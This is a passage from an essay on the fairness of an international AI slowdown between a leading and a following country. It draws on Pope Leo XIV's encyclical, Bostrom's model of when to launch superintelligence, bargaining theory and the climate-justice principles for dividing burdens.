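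Leo writes in paragraph 201 that the bodies set up to protect a global common good have weakened, partly because countries lack the will to support or reform them. He calls international organisations, particularly the United Nations, "essential" in paragraph 226, but says they need profound reforms.

His comments on the AI race apply to both rivals. In paragraph 110 he asks people to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from a competition for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, driven by desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. In paragraph 185 he criticises both powers that want to preserve their supremacy and those that want to seize it. He names no countries there, but the descriptions fit a country that is ahead and one that is behind. In paragraph 200, on weapons, he calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race.

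Leo supports slowing in principle. In paragraph 106 he says "a slower pace in adopting AI" is sometimes justified, because laws and safeguards develop more slowly than the technology. Slower adoption doesn't require slower development, since hospitals could wait to use a model while its maker trained the next one. But in paragraph 107 he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which could cover development too. He doesn't set a limit on compute in these passages or settle whether a country should slow down if its rival refuses.

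Neither rival can easily claim the pope's support for its whole position. Keeping AI chips out of China is hard to reconcile with paragraph 67 unless the danger justifies it, and an all-out Chinese effort to catch up is hard to reconcile with paragraphs 110 and 185. In Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026), the technology researcher Elham Tabassi called the encyclical aspirational and did not expect it to drive legislation, but she hoped it would broaden an American debate preoccupied with "winning the race".

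### Versions without Catholic theology

Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. Scientists from China and the West reached a similar conclusion about AI without relying on that belief when they met in Venice in September 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computing's Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. In their joint statement, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they argue that countries should treat AI safety as a global public good because the dangers cross borders.

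The scientists proposed an international body to make sure states register advanced models and agree on warning signs that would trigger action. They also wanted global funds for independent safety research, which would eventually reach a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

Only some of what "AI safety" covers is a public good. A lower risk of catastrophe is one. Everyone can use a safety technique at once, but a laboratory can keep it secret, and the owner of a safe model can sell or refuse access to it. The Venice scientists also suggested making access to markets depend on meeting safety standards, which would give countries a reason not to free-ride. Their statement goes beyond economics and concerns a common good, in that they were saying what countries ought to do together.

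The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang takes the whole world as the starting point for political thought. In *The Tianxia System* (2005) and later books, he revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which he traces to the Zhou dynasty about three thousand years ago. He argues that Western political thought treats the nation-state as the largest political unit, so countries use international bodies to bargain for their own interests and nobody represents the world as a whole. In a tianxia order, no country would be an outsider, and governments would try to reduce hostility between them before trying to maximise their own gains.

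Zhao also sets a stricter standard for progress than economists usually do. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when at least one party gains and nobody loses. Zhao asks for what he calls a Confucian improvement, in which each party gains only if the others gain as well. A slowdown that made the United States much better off and left China no better or worse off would be a Pareto improvement, but Zhao would reject it.

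William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, objected in 2008 that tianxia could replace Western dominance with a new hierarchy centred on China, like the old imperial order. Zhao replies that a future tianxia would belong to the world and not to any one country. This answers doubts about his intentions, but he still has to explain who would run the new institutions and how weaker countries could resist them.

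The Chinese government has its own doctrine, a "community with a shared future for mankind". Xi has promoted it since 2013, and China added it to the preamble of its constitution in 2018. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) applies similar ideas to AI. It affirms that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

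The doctrine gives outside countries a claim that American proposals often leave out. But that claim belongs to states, so it does little for a citizen whose own government ignores her, even though Leo insists in paragraph 58 that individuals are what matter. The doctrine also includes development in what countries share, so it is easier to use against a slowdown than for one.

### Four questions to ask of a slowdown

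These traditions disagree about God, the state and the individual, but together they suggest a test for a slowdown. Every country counts as a member of the community in this test, because a catastrophe could reach all of them.

1. Does the slowdown have an aim that every member has reason to share? Preventing a catastrophe is such an aim. Keeping one country ahead is not, unless the lead is needed for safety.
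2. Does every member have a part in deciding? Smaller countries could act through representatives they accept, without a veto for each. By subsidiarity, a joint body should decide only what countries cannot handle separately, such as limits on the most dangerous systems, and leave AI in schools to each of them.
3. Does it avoid sacrificing any member for the rest? A country is sacrificed if it loses its independence, its security or its people's chance to develop so that others can be safe. Paying more than others is not enough.
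4. Do all members have access to what the slowdown gains? This covers the safety methods that researchers develop and, once safe systems arrive, some means of using them. It does not require equal shares.

The first question can be read strictly, so that governments must care about the shared aim for its own sake, or loosely, so that each needs only a good reason to want it. Hussain and Kohn describe a "private society", in which people fill every public post only for the pay. Many philosophers think such a society lacks something even if it runs well, and it may also fail when doing the right thing requires personal sacrifice. Hussain and Kohn give the example of Elliot Richardson, the US attorney general who resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. An AI treaty might similarly depend on an engineer willing to report her own country's hidden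 data centre. Rivals can begin with the loose reading, but the treaty will then depend more on inspectors.

The treaty that would halve the risk of catastrophe while fixing the American lead for ten years passes the first question, which concerns its aim. It fails the second if only the United States and China wrote it, because they would have settled a matter that concerns everyone. The third depends on whether the United States could use its lead to coerce other countries, and the fourth on whether it shared what it learned about safety.

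### Carr's objection

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr argued that powerful countries mistake their own advantage for everyone's. He was attacking the "harmony of interests", the belief that each nation serves the whole world by pursuing its own true interest. Nineteenth-century Britain recommended free trade to all nations and, as the leading manufacturer, had the most to gain from it. Countries trying to build their own industries often preferred tariffs. Carr quoted a Yugoslav foreign minister who said in 1931 that markets might eventually balance on their own, but at the expense of the weakest.

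Carr similarly argued that every country wanted peace, but that some wanted to keep what they had without fighting and others wanted to change the distribution without fighting. Calling peace a common interest allowed the satisfied countries to treat anyone who challenged the existing order as an enemy of mankind. They often did so sincerely, which made the error harder to see.

The argument carries over to AI if "safety" replaces "peace". Both rivals want to avoid a catastrophe, but the leader wants to stay ahead while doing so and the follower wants to catch up first. Ma Jihua had this kind of suspicion about Amodei's essay. In the Brookings discussion, the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee noted that Anthropic was represented beside the pope when he presented the encyclical, and that the company might not share his goals. Carr's argument applies to followers too, since an equal right to develop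 AI is a convenient principle for a country that is behind.

One reply to Carr's objection is that a claim can be true even if it suits the person making it. An uncontrolled AI system could kill people in both countries, no matter who first warned about it. The Chinese scientists in Venice also signed the warning, though they had no obvious interest in preserving an American lead. The objection is therefore stronger against the proposed terms of a slowdown than against its aim.

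Defenders of the common good can also say that they never believed in a natural harmony of interests. In paragraph 61, Leo XIV calls it an illusion to think that pursuing one's own progress is enough to benefit everyone. If interests naturally coincided, nobody would need institutions to protect the common good. But Carr could answer that strong countries usually design those institutions. A place in them is worth little to a country that depends on the leader for chips or loans, so the second of the four questions has to cover whether a member could realistically refuse.

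Carr did not think that politics was only about self-interest. He argued that pure realism gives people no goal to act for, and that those who gain most from an international order can keep it only by making it tolerable to those who gain least. His argument suggests that if a country leading in AI asks others to slow down for the common good but makes no substantial concession itself, they have good reason to suspect that the common good it describes is its own advantage.

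### When the common good conflicts with fair shares

Suppose researchers discover that one kind of training run can produce a system that nobody can shut down. Governments hold an emergency meeting where every country has a voice. The only plan they can start immediately is to stop all such runs for a year. No country would lose its independence or security, and all would receive the safety methods developed during that year.

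Stopping the runs would cost 100 billion dollars. China's newest data centres happen to suit only this kind of run, so China would bear 80 billion and the United States 20 billion, even though both added equally to the danger and the United States is richer. The governments could negotiate a fairer division, but that would take a year, and the runs would continue during the talks.

The plan passes on all four questions. Hussain and Kohn compare such situations to a fire in the family home, when everyone must save the house without arguing over whose room to save first. They call this a communal view of the common good, because members set aside their separate interests. On a distributive view, the common good includes a principle for settling competing claims. The runs should stop immediately on the communal view, but on the distributive view it is unjust for a plan to make China pay four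 times as much as a richer country that is equally responsible for the danger.

Aquinas held that a law which spreads burdens unequally is unjust even if it serves the common good, and that it does not bind anyone's conscience, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. An AI system that nobody can shut down would surely count as disorder, so China should stop its runs, but it need not agree to bear the cost. Even an equal split would leave the United States owing China 30 billion dollars, and the emergency would not excuse a refusal to pay after it had ended.

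## Gains and losses, and what they are compared with

In the emergency plan, every cost was in dollars and everyone knew what would happen without a deal. Real slowdown policies are harder to judge because they delay cures as well as profits, and because the countries disagree about what would happen without a deal. China might gain from a treaty compared with an all-out race but lose compared with an equal partnership. Whether the treaty looks fair can therefore depend on the baseline, the situation it is compared with.

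### What a slowdown costs and what it gives

Slowing AI development delays any benefits it would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which advanced AI might eventually prevent. Economic growth from AI would also come later. These losses would fall on people everywhere, including those whose governments had no part in the policy.

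A slowdown can also shorten the leader's lead or freeze the follower in second place.

During a pause, some of the chips and data centres that companies acquired to train larger models could stand idle. The loss may be smaller than it looks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that, at full speed, uses half its compute to make AI more capable and 5 per cent for safety. The company could then give the compute used for capabilities to customers or safety researchers, though investors who had paid for a better model would still be disappointed.

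An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn what it does for the army. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. Gan's own model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so it probably understates the losses from inspection.

A badly designed slowdown can cause further losses. Bostrom mentions an exemption for national security, which would push AI work from civilian companies into the military. He also mentions a pause so early that people think it pointless and refuse a later one.

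The main gain is a lower risk of catastrophe. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 per cent under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. He offers these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. What researchers learn about safety also keeps protecting people after a pause ends. In his model, one year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent.

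Governments would also have more time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* counts this as a benefit of slower progress, but it counts as a loss that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. The Chinese government would be unlikely to see that as a loss. Some of the items on the list are therefore gains or losses only from one side's point of view.

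### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to quantify the losses from delay. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when they should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

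(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk, because waiting could make the launch safer. His second model therefore looks for the best delay. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *n* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* the risk if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best delay in years is

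*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*) ],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. It is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and there should be no delay at all if it starts at 10 per cent.

If the launch has a 20 per cent risk of failure, for example, waiting a year lowers that risk by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but they lose a very long life only in the 80 per cent of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is also about 2 per cent. Waiting much longer than a year loses more lives than it saves.

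In later versions of the model, safety research can speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom concludes that developers should usually move fast until then and pause for months or a few years before releasing it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in its main scenario, where a month of delay is worth more early than late. This is because pausing is itself dangerous once existing models are dangerous, and because part of the harm that safety research could have prevented has already happened by then. The paper accepts that a late month could be worth more if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

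In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he has set future people aside and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, which limits how much a government could conclude from it. The consent objection is harder to assess, since a dying patient has not consented to a delay either. Unlike extinction, though, a delay can be ended if it turns out to be a mistake.

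Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His formula therefore treats a one-in-five chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in five. This raises a fairness problem, because most people would find the certain deaths much harder to justify to the victims.

Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. But he leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would gain more than others. His figure of 1,400 years depends on everyone getting the new medicine. If the leading country kept it for its own citizens for twenty years, people elsewhere would lose much less from a slowdown than his model implies, and would have less reason to accept the risk of a launch.

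### An invented race between two countries

Suppose country A leads in AI and country B follows. If they race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100 points. Otherwise A gets 60 points and B gets 30. Their expected values are

A: 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28

B: 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4.

A slowdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent. It would also shrink the total prize from 90 points to 80, because medicine and growth would arrive later, but the two countries could divide those 80 points as they liked, for example by sharing the income from AI. Together they could expect

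0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 66.

The race gives the two sides 32 points in total, and the slowdown would give them 34 more. Both can gain, but first they have to agree on how to divide the points.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is what it gets for itself, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival. If A and B each received 33 points, A would gain 5 in absolute terms and B would gain 29, but A would lose its 24-point advantage.

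The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states often refuse such bargains, since a partner who gains more today may be a stronger enemy later. He expressed this in a formula. If a state gains *V* from a deal and its partner gains *W*, the deal is worth

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to that state, where *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Equal shares are worth 5 − 24*k* to A, so A will refuse them if *k* is more than about 0.21. Showing that cooperation pays in the long run does not answer Grieco's point. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes, a realist can always recount the same payoffs as differences.

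But concern for relative gains need not prevent an agreement here. If *k* is 1 for both countries, each will insist on at least about 11 of the 34 extra points, so there are many ways to divide them that both would accept. The more the countries care about the gap, the closer the split must be to equal. An equal split gives A 45 points and B 21, which leaves the gap at 24.

A lead in AI is different because it cannot be shared. A treaty can make both countries richer and safer, but if A is six months ahead of B, every month that B catches up is a month that A loses. Grieco's formula counts only changes in the gap, so it suits a leader that wants to keep its advantage better than it suits a follower that objects to the advantage itself.

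How much relative gains matter depends partly on how many states are competing. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal accepted that they obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less among several. In a larger group, a state that turns down a good bargain with one rival falls behind all the others that accept similar bargains. Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell, that Snidal had avoided the problem through his choice of assumptions. The dispute matters little for AI at present, because the United States and China are close to the two-state case, where Snidal agreed with Grieco.

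In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell traced states' concern about their rivals' gains to the situation they are in, instead of assuming that some of them want to be ahead. A state has reason to fear its rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack it successfully. If war would do both sides too much harm, the same two states can cooperate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reaches a similar result in a model of AI competition. The model represents the winner's advantage as a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing, and at lower values it gets some of the benefits. The smaller the advantage, the less the countries need to fear a catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable. Limits on what the leader may do with its lead, such as a ban on using AI against the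 other side's nuclear forces, might therefore persuade a follower to accept a gap it would otherwise refuse.

### Four baselines

Suppose A and B choose the division that leaves the gap unchanged, with 45 points for A and 21 for B. The table compares this division with four baselines. The third is the position before the race, which counts as zero because neither country had yet won a prize or risked a catastrophe. The fourth is what A and B would get if they could build AI together with the same 5 per cent risk, earn 100 points by not duplicating each other's work, and split the points equally.

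| Baseline | A | B | What 45–21 means for A | What 45–21 means for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race as it is | 28 | 4 | +17 | +17 |
| Equal shares of the slowdown | 33 | 33 | +12 | −12 |
| Before the race | 0 | 0 | +45 | +21 |
| Joint project | 42.5 | 42.5 | +2.5 | −21.5 |

Governments usually compare a treaty with what they expect to happen without it, which here is a race to build superintelligence, but they may be wrong about the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes the common American belief that it has already begun, because China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. If the paper is right, a treaty that compensated China for not racing might reward restraint that China would have shown anyway.

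Anyone who starts from equal shares needs to justify equality between states, which Nagel would reject. They also have to decide what to make equal. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares for the two countries would give each American about four times as much as each Chinese citizen.

Measuring gains and losses from the position before the race seems more neutral, but it requires choosing a date. China would prefer one before October 2022, when the United States first put broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China. A later date would treat those limits as part of the starting point.

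Comparing a policy's results with those of a joint project shows how much is lost through rivalry. A could object that B never owned half of any such project and so has not lost it. This objection is good if the two countries could not trust each other enough to work together, but weak if the only obstacle is A's refusal, because A would then be using its own choice as an excuse. G. A. Cohen made the same argument about talented people who demand high pay and then defend it by saying they would work less without it.

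The right baseline depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to sign has to compare the agreement with the race, because it will face the race if it refuses. Someone judging whether the terms are fair also has to ask how the race came to be so much worse for one side.

### Treaties that leave every state better off

The American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach think a treaty should not try to answer that second question. In their book *Climate Change Justice* (2010), they proposed a rule they call International Paretianism, under which all states must believe that the treaty makes them better off "by their lights". They offered this as a practical constraint, not an ethical principle, since no state has to sign a treaty it expects to lose from. In *International Paretianism* (2013), they say that the rule excludes nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty,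 and they urge other writers to stop trying to use such treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth.

In the invented race, the rule allows any division that gives A at least 28 points and B at least 4. A could take 62 and leave B with 4, B could take 38 and leave A with 28, or they could split the points equally. Under the rule, the two countries should therefore make a deal, but they get little help in choosing which one.

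Critics say that it also favours the strong. Posner had earlier argued with Cass Sunstein that the countries with most to gain from lower emissions, such as India and much of Africa, should pay the United States to reduce its own. Many people thought the payments should go the other way, since rich countries had produced most of the past emissions. With AI, the country behind could similarly end up compensating the leader, whose advantage makes it reluctant to stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may have reason to join a treaty. If that country is still not interested, the paper suggests that the country behind could offer it concessions.

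Another problem with the words "by their lights" is that a government can gain by denying the danger. Suppose A's leaders wrongly believe that the race carries only a 5 per cent risk. They will value the race at 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52 points instead of 28, and will refuse any treaty that gives A less. That leaves at most 14 points for B. A government that understood the danger could get the same result by claiming to believe the risk was that low.

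Posner and Weisbach can reply that a just treaty prevents no deaths if nobody signs it. They also hold that states have a duty to join a climate agreement and not to free-ride on others. Their rule is a reasonable test of whether a slowdown treaty could exist, but a treaty that passes it can still divide the gains very unfairly.

### Two ways to divide the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash looked for a division that two rational parties would agree on and that met four conditions.

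1. It wastes nothing, so neither party could have more without the other having less.
2. It treats the parties alike if their situations are alike.
3. It does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains.
4. It does not change if the parties lose options that they would not have chosen anyway.

Nash proved that only one division meets all four, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If A gains *g* of the 34 extra points, B gains 34 − *g*, and the product *g*(34 − *g*) is largest when *g* is 17. A therefore gets 28 + 17 = 45 points and B gets 4 + 17 = 21.

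This result is easy to defend as fair if the starting point is fair. Tossing a coin for all 34 extra points would also give each country an expected gain of 17. But Nash assumed that the parties have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences, and neither assumption is likely to hold for Washington and Beijing. A lasting agreement may also be harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that expect to live with a deal for a long time have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

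Some economists reject Nash's fourth condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with one about how a party fares when its opportunities improve. According to *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, they objected that under Nash's rule a party can end up with less when its options improve. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

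In the original example this makes no difference. A could get at most 62 points and B at most 38, so each could gain up to 34, and both solutions give each of them half of that gain. Now suppose B has too few data centres and engineers to use more than 22 points.

- The most A can gain is still 62 − 28 = 34.
- The most B can gain is now 22 − 4 = 18.
- If each gets the same fraction *f* of its maximum, then 34*f* + 18*f* = 34, so *f* is about 0.65.
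- A gets 28 + 34*f*, or about 50.2 points, and B gets 4 + 18*f*, or about 15.8.

Nash's solution still gives 45 and 21, because B can use 21 points and the lost options do not affect the result. The two rules therefore disagree about whether a lower limit on what a country could use should reduce its share, even when the limit is no lower than that share. Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer, that it should, makes some sense if B's limit comes from geography, but much less if B has few data centres because A would not sell it chips. In that case A's share rises by about 5 points because of a weakness that A caused.

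Equal shares would give each country 33 points if B could use its share. They appeal to B because they ignore how each country would do in a race. But A would gain only 5 points over the race, and inspections could use that up. Gan finds that an agreement can last only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating uses up no more than either country gains from cooperating. A treaty with equal shares can therefore be more fragile than one with unequal shares. If monitoring took 10 points from each country, A would leave a treaty with equal shares, but both would stay in one that gave each of them 17 points more than the race.

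### When one side changes the baseline

So far the race has been a fixed fact. Now suppose that before the talks begin, A introduces export controls that make it harder for B to buy chips. B's prize in the race falls from 30 points to 20, while A's stays at 60. B can now expect

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4.

The slowdown is still worth a total of 66 points, but the race is now worth only 24. Nash's solution divides the difference of 42 equally, so A gets 28 + 21 = 49 points and B gets −4 + 21 = 17. The controls have moved 4 points from B to A without making anyone safer or producing anything. A could truthfully say that B now gains more from the treaty than before, 21 points instead of 17, but this is because A has made B's alternative worse. B would also now do worse in the race than if neither country had started it, so B is bargaining partly to escape a harm.

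The political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between two ideas of justice explains why people judge this so differently. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he described justice as mutual advantage, under which terms are fair if rational parties would accept them out of self-interest, given what each could expect without a deal. By this standard, 49 for A and 17 for B is as just as 45 and 21, because B's position really is weaker. He contrasted this with justice as impartiality, under which terms are fair if everyone could reasonably accept them whatever their bargaining power. A would then have to justify its extra 4 points with a reason B could accept, and having made B's alternative worse is not such a reason.

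Barry discussed an older example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring rooms, and each can hear the other. Luke would rather have silence than both of them playing at once, but Matthew would rather they both played. Braithwaite calculated that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, because Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. Rawls objected that dividing things by "threat advantage" is hardly a conception of justice. A government that minds an AI race less than its rival does is in Matthew's position.

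An important strength of justice as mutual advantage is that it gives each party a reason to comply, but that reason lasts only as long as the balance of power. If B later learned to make its own chips, it would stand to gain more from the race and would have grounds to demand new terms. Because AI changes so fast, a treaty based only on bargaining power might need renegotiating every year.

Some defenders of mutual advantage also limit what may count as the starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that nobody may bargain from a position gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that person. If A only refuses to sell its own chips, B is no worse off than if A did not exist, so Gauthier's rule might allow the controls. But if A presses other countries to stop selling to B, the rule seems to forbid A to profit from the controls. The danger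 of AI might still justify them, but that would not show that A may keep the 4 points.

An impartial judge would not necessarily give each country 33 points. A could argue that its companies had done most of the work, and B that its people were poorer, and the judge would have to weigh both claims. Whatever the judge decided, the deal would still need A's signature. In this example A could accept equal shares, because 33 points are more than the 28 it expects from racing. If its prize for the race were 70 points instead of 60, it could expect 36 from racing, and equal shares would leave it 3 points worse off.

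## Principles for dividing the burden

Weighing the leader's work against the follower's poverty requires principles. Climate ethics is the obvious place to look for them, since climate treaties also require some countries to give up more than others for a safety that everyone shares. Writers on climate ethics have mostly defended one of five principles. Three place the burden on those who caused the problem, those who benefit, or those most able to bear it. The other two divide the right to keep polluting, either equally among everyone or among countries in proportion to what they already emit.

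A treaty that capped compute would have to divide both permission to use compute and the cost of running the agreement, including inspectors, monitoring equipment and safety research. The two can be divided separately, so one country could keep most of the compute and pay most of the cost.

In this example, A is again the leader and B the follower, but the figures are new and there is a third country, C, which is poor and builds no frontier AI. A uses 80 units of compute, B uses 16 and C uses 4. B has four times as many people as A, and C has five times as many. A earns 50 per cent of the three countries' combined income, B 35 per cent and C 15 per cent, so the average income in A is nearly six times that in B and nearly seventeen times that in C. The treaty costs 100 a year to run and caps the three countries' total compute at 50 units.

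### Those who caused the problem pay

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue starts from the rule, which parents everywhere teach, that you should clean up your own mess. If a country enriches itself by imposing burdens on others without their consent, it has taken an unfair advantage, and the others may demand that it carry extra burdens at least until the advantage is gone. Shue was writing about rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. If past compute measures each country's contribution to the danger of AI, his rule would have A carry 80 of the 100, B 16 and C 4.

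Industrial countries often reply that nobody knew carbon dioxide was harmful when they began burning coal. Shue answers that ignorance is a good reason not to punish them, but it doesn't justify making others pay for the damage. Someone who accidentally makes a mess and expects a neighbour to clean it up is treating the neighbour as a servant. Simon Caney, in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (2010), finds it unfair to charge people heavily for harm they could not have foreseen, so he limits what they owe to what they gained from causing it. AI developers could hardly plead ignorance, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.

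A more serious objection is that causing part of a problem is not always wrong. Blomfield (2023) explains that the principle usually assumes polluters have exceeded their fair share, so it cannot be applied without a definition of a fair share. There is no agreed definition for compute. Blomfield also argues that writers on climate justice overlook other ways of contributing unjustly to a problem. In AI, these might include publishing a powerful model that anyone can modify, or selling chips and the machines used to make them. If such sales count, Taiwan might owe something for the chips it exports, and the Netherlands for its chipmaking machines.

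By most measures the United States would bear the largest share of the burden. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün et al., 2026) cites figures that put American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's. Spending is only a rough guide to the danger created, and these figures leave out any investment by the Chinese state. China would bear a smaller share and a poor country almost none, but China's late start would not exempt it. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) rejects both the denial of historical responsibility and the idea that a country may develop however it likes.

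### Those most able to pay

Shue's second principle is that when several parties have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three parties with 90, 30 and 9 units of resources, each contributing a third. If a unit is $100 of yearly income and nobody can survive on less than $750, the poorest party is left with $600, too little to survive on, even though it gives only 3 units and the richest gives 30.

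Dividing the treaty's cost in proportion to income would mean 50 for A, 35 for B and 15 for C. Shue criticises this kind of flat rate. He would want a higher rate for A and would charge nothing to people who lack essentials, even for their own cooperation. He compares charging them to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof. If many people in C lack food and clean water, C pays nothing, and A and B pay about 59 and 41.

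Rich countries that build no frontier AI, such as Switzerland, would have reason to object to paying to control a danger created in California and Hangzhou. Caney considers the same complaint about climate change. When the people who caused the harm have died, somebody blameless has to bear the cost, whether the rich, the poor or the victims, and he thinks the rich have the least to complain about. This argument is persuasive for nineteenth-century emissions but much weaker for AI, because the companies creating the danger still exist and can afford to pay. Switzerland could reasonably insist that they pay first.

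Under this principle the United States would again pay most. China has a very large economy but a much lower average income, so it would pay a substantial amount, but at a lower rate. Caney's later handbook chapter, *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, adds that applying ability to pay to one problem alone makes little sense. A rich country that already spends heavily on development aid could pay less towards a climate treaty than an equally rich one that does not, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty.

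Combining the issues might make agreement harder to reach. Caney replies that it sometimes makes agreement possible, as when negotiators added finance and substitute technologies to the talks on the ozone layer.

### Those who benefit pay

In climate ethics, this principle usually concerns people who gained from the emissions. It seems to fill a gap, since people who inherit wealth from an industrial economy have benefited from coal they did not burn. Shue makes a related point by comparing a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh the same year. The Belgian child did nothing wrong, but she can expect better medical care, food and schooling, partly because earlier Belgians industrialised.

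Caney's main objection concerns a poor Indian peasant who has no electricity but benefits from somebody else's excessive use of it. She is still far below the standard of living she should have under any plausible theory of justice. It would be unfair to charge her simply because she is slightly better off than she would otherwise be.

An AI treaty also protects people, and its cost could be divided according to how many people it protects in each country. A would pay 10, B 40 and C 50. C, the poorest country, would pay half the bill, and its payment would be nearly seventeen times as heavy as A's relative to income. The proposal that India should pay the United States to cut its emissions follows the same pattern, as would a factory owner charging the neighbours for a filter on his chimney because they breathe the air.

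Other measures of benefit give very different shares. If benefit means what people would pay for the same protection, and that amount rises in proportion to income, the shares become 50, 35 and 15. These are the same as under ability to pay, so the benefit principle adds nothing. If benefit means profit from frontier AI, A bears the largest share and C bears little or none, much as under the principle that those who caused the problem should bear the burden.

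The principle is therefore defensible only in a narrow form. It is fair to ask people who profit from creating a danger to help pay for controlling it, provided they have enough to live on. American AI companies and their investors would then pay the most, followed by their Chinese counterparts. A farmer in a poor country who uses a free chatbot would owe nothing, and no one would have to pay merely because the controls made them safer.

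### Equal shares per head

Dividing permission to use compute raises different questions from dividing the costs. If compute is capped at 50 units and every person gets an equal share, A receives 5 units, B receives 20 and C receives 25. The usual argument for equal shares of emissions is that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a greater right to fill it. That argument does not apply as directly to chips, which people designed, built and paid for.

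A defender of equal shares can answer that the treaty divides permission to expose the world to a limited amount of risk, not the chips themselves, and that no country owned that permission beforehand. Governments often restrict how people use dangerous things they own. But A would have to switch off 75 of its 80 units, and it could fairly expect some consideration for people who had invested lawfully.

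Caney rejects equal shares of emissions for other reasons. He argues that countries that recently emitted too much should now receive less, and that the poor have a stronger claim than the rich because they need energy to escape poverty. By this reasoning, A would receive even less than 5.

If permits were allocated by population, China would receive about four times as many as the United States, and India slightly more than China. Ethiopia would receive more than a third as many as the United States, but it has almost no data centres in which to use them. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' map of the world's 500 most powerful known supercomputers shows hardly any in Africa.

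### Grandfathering

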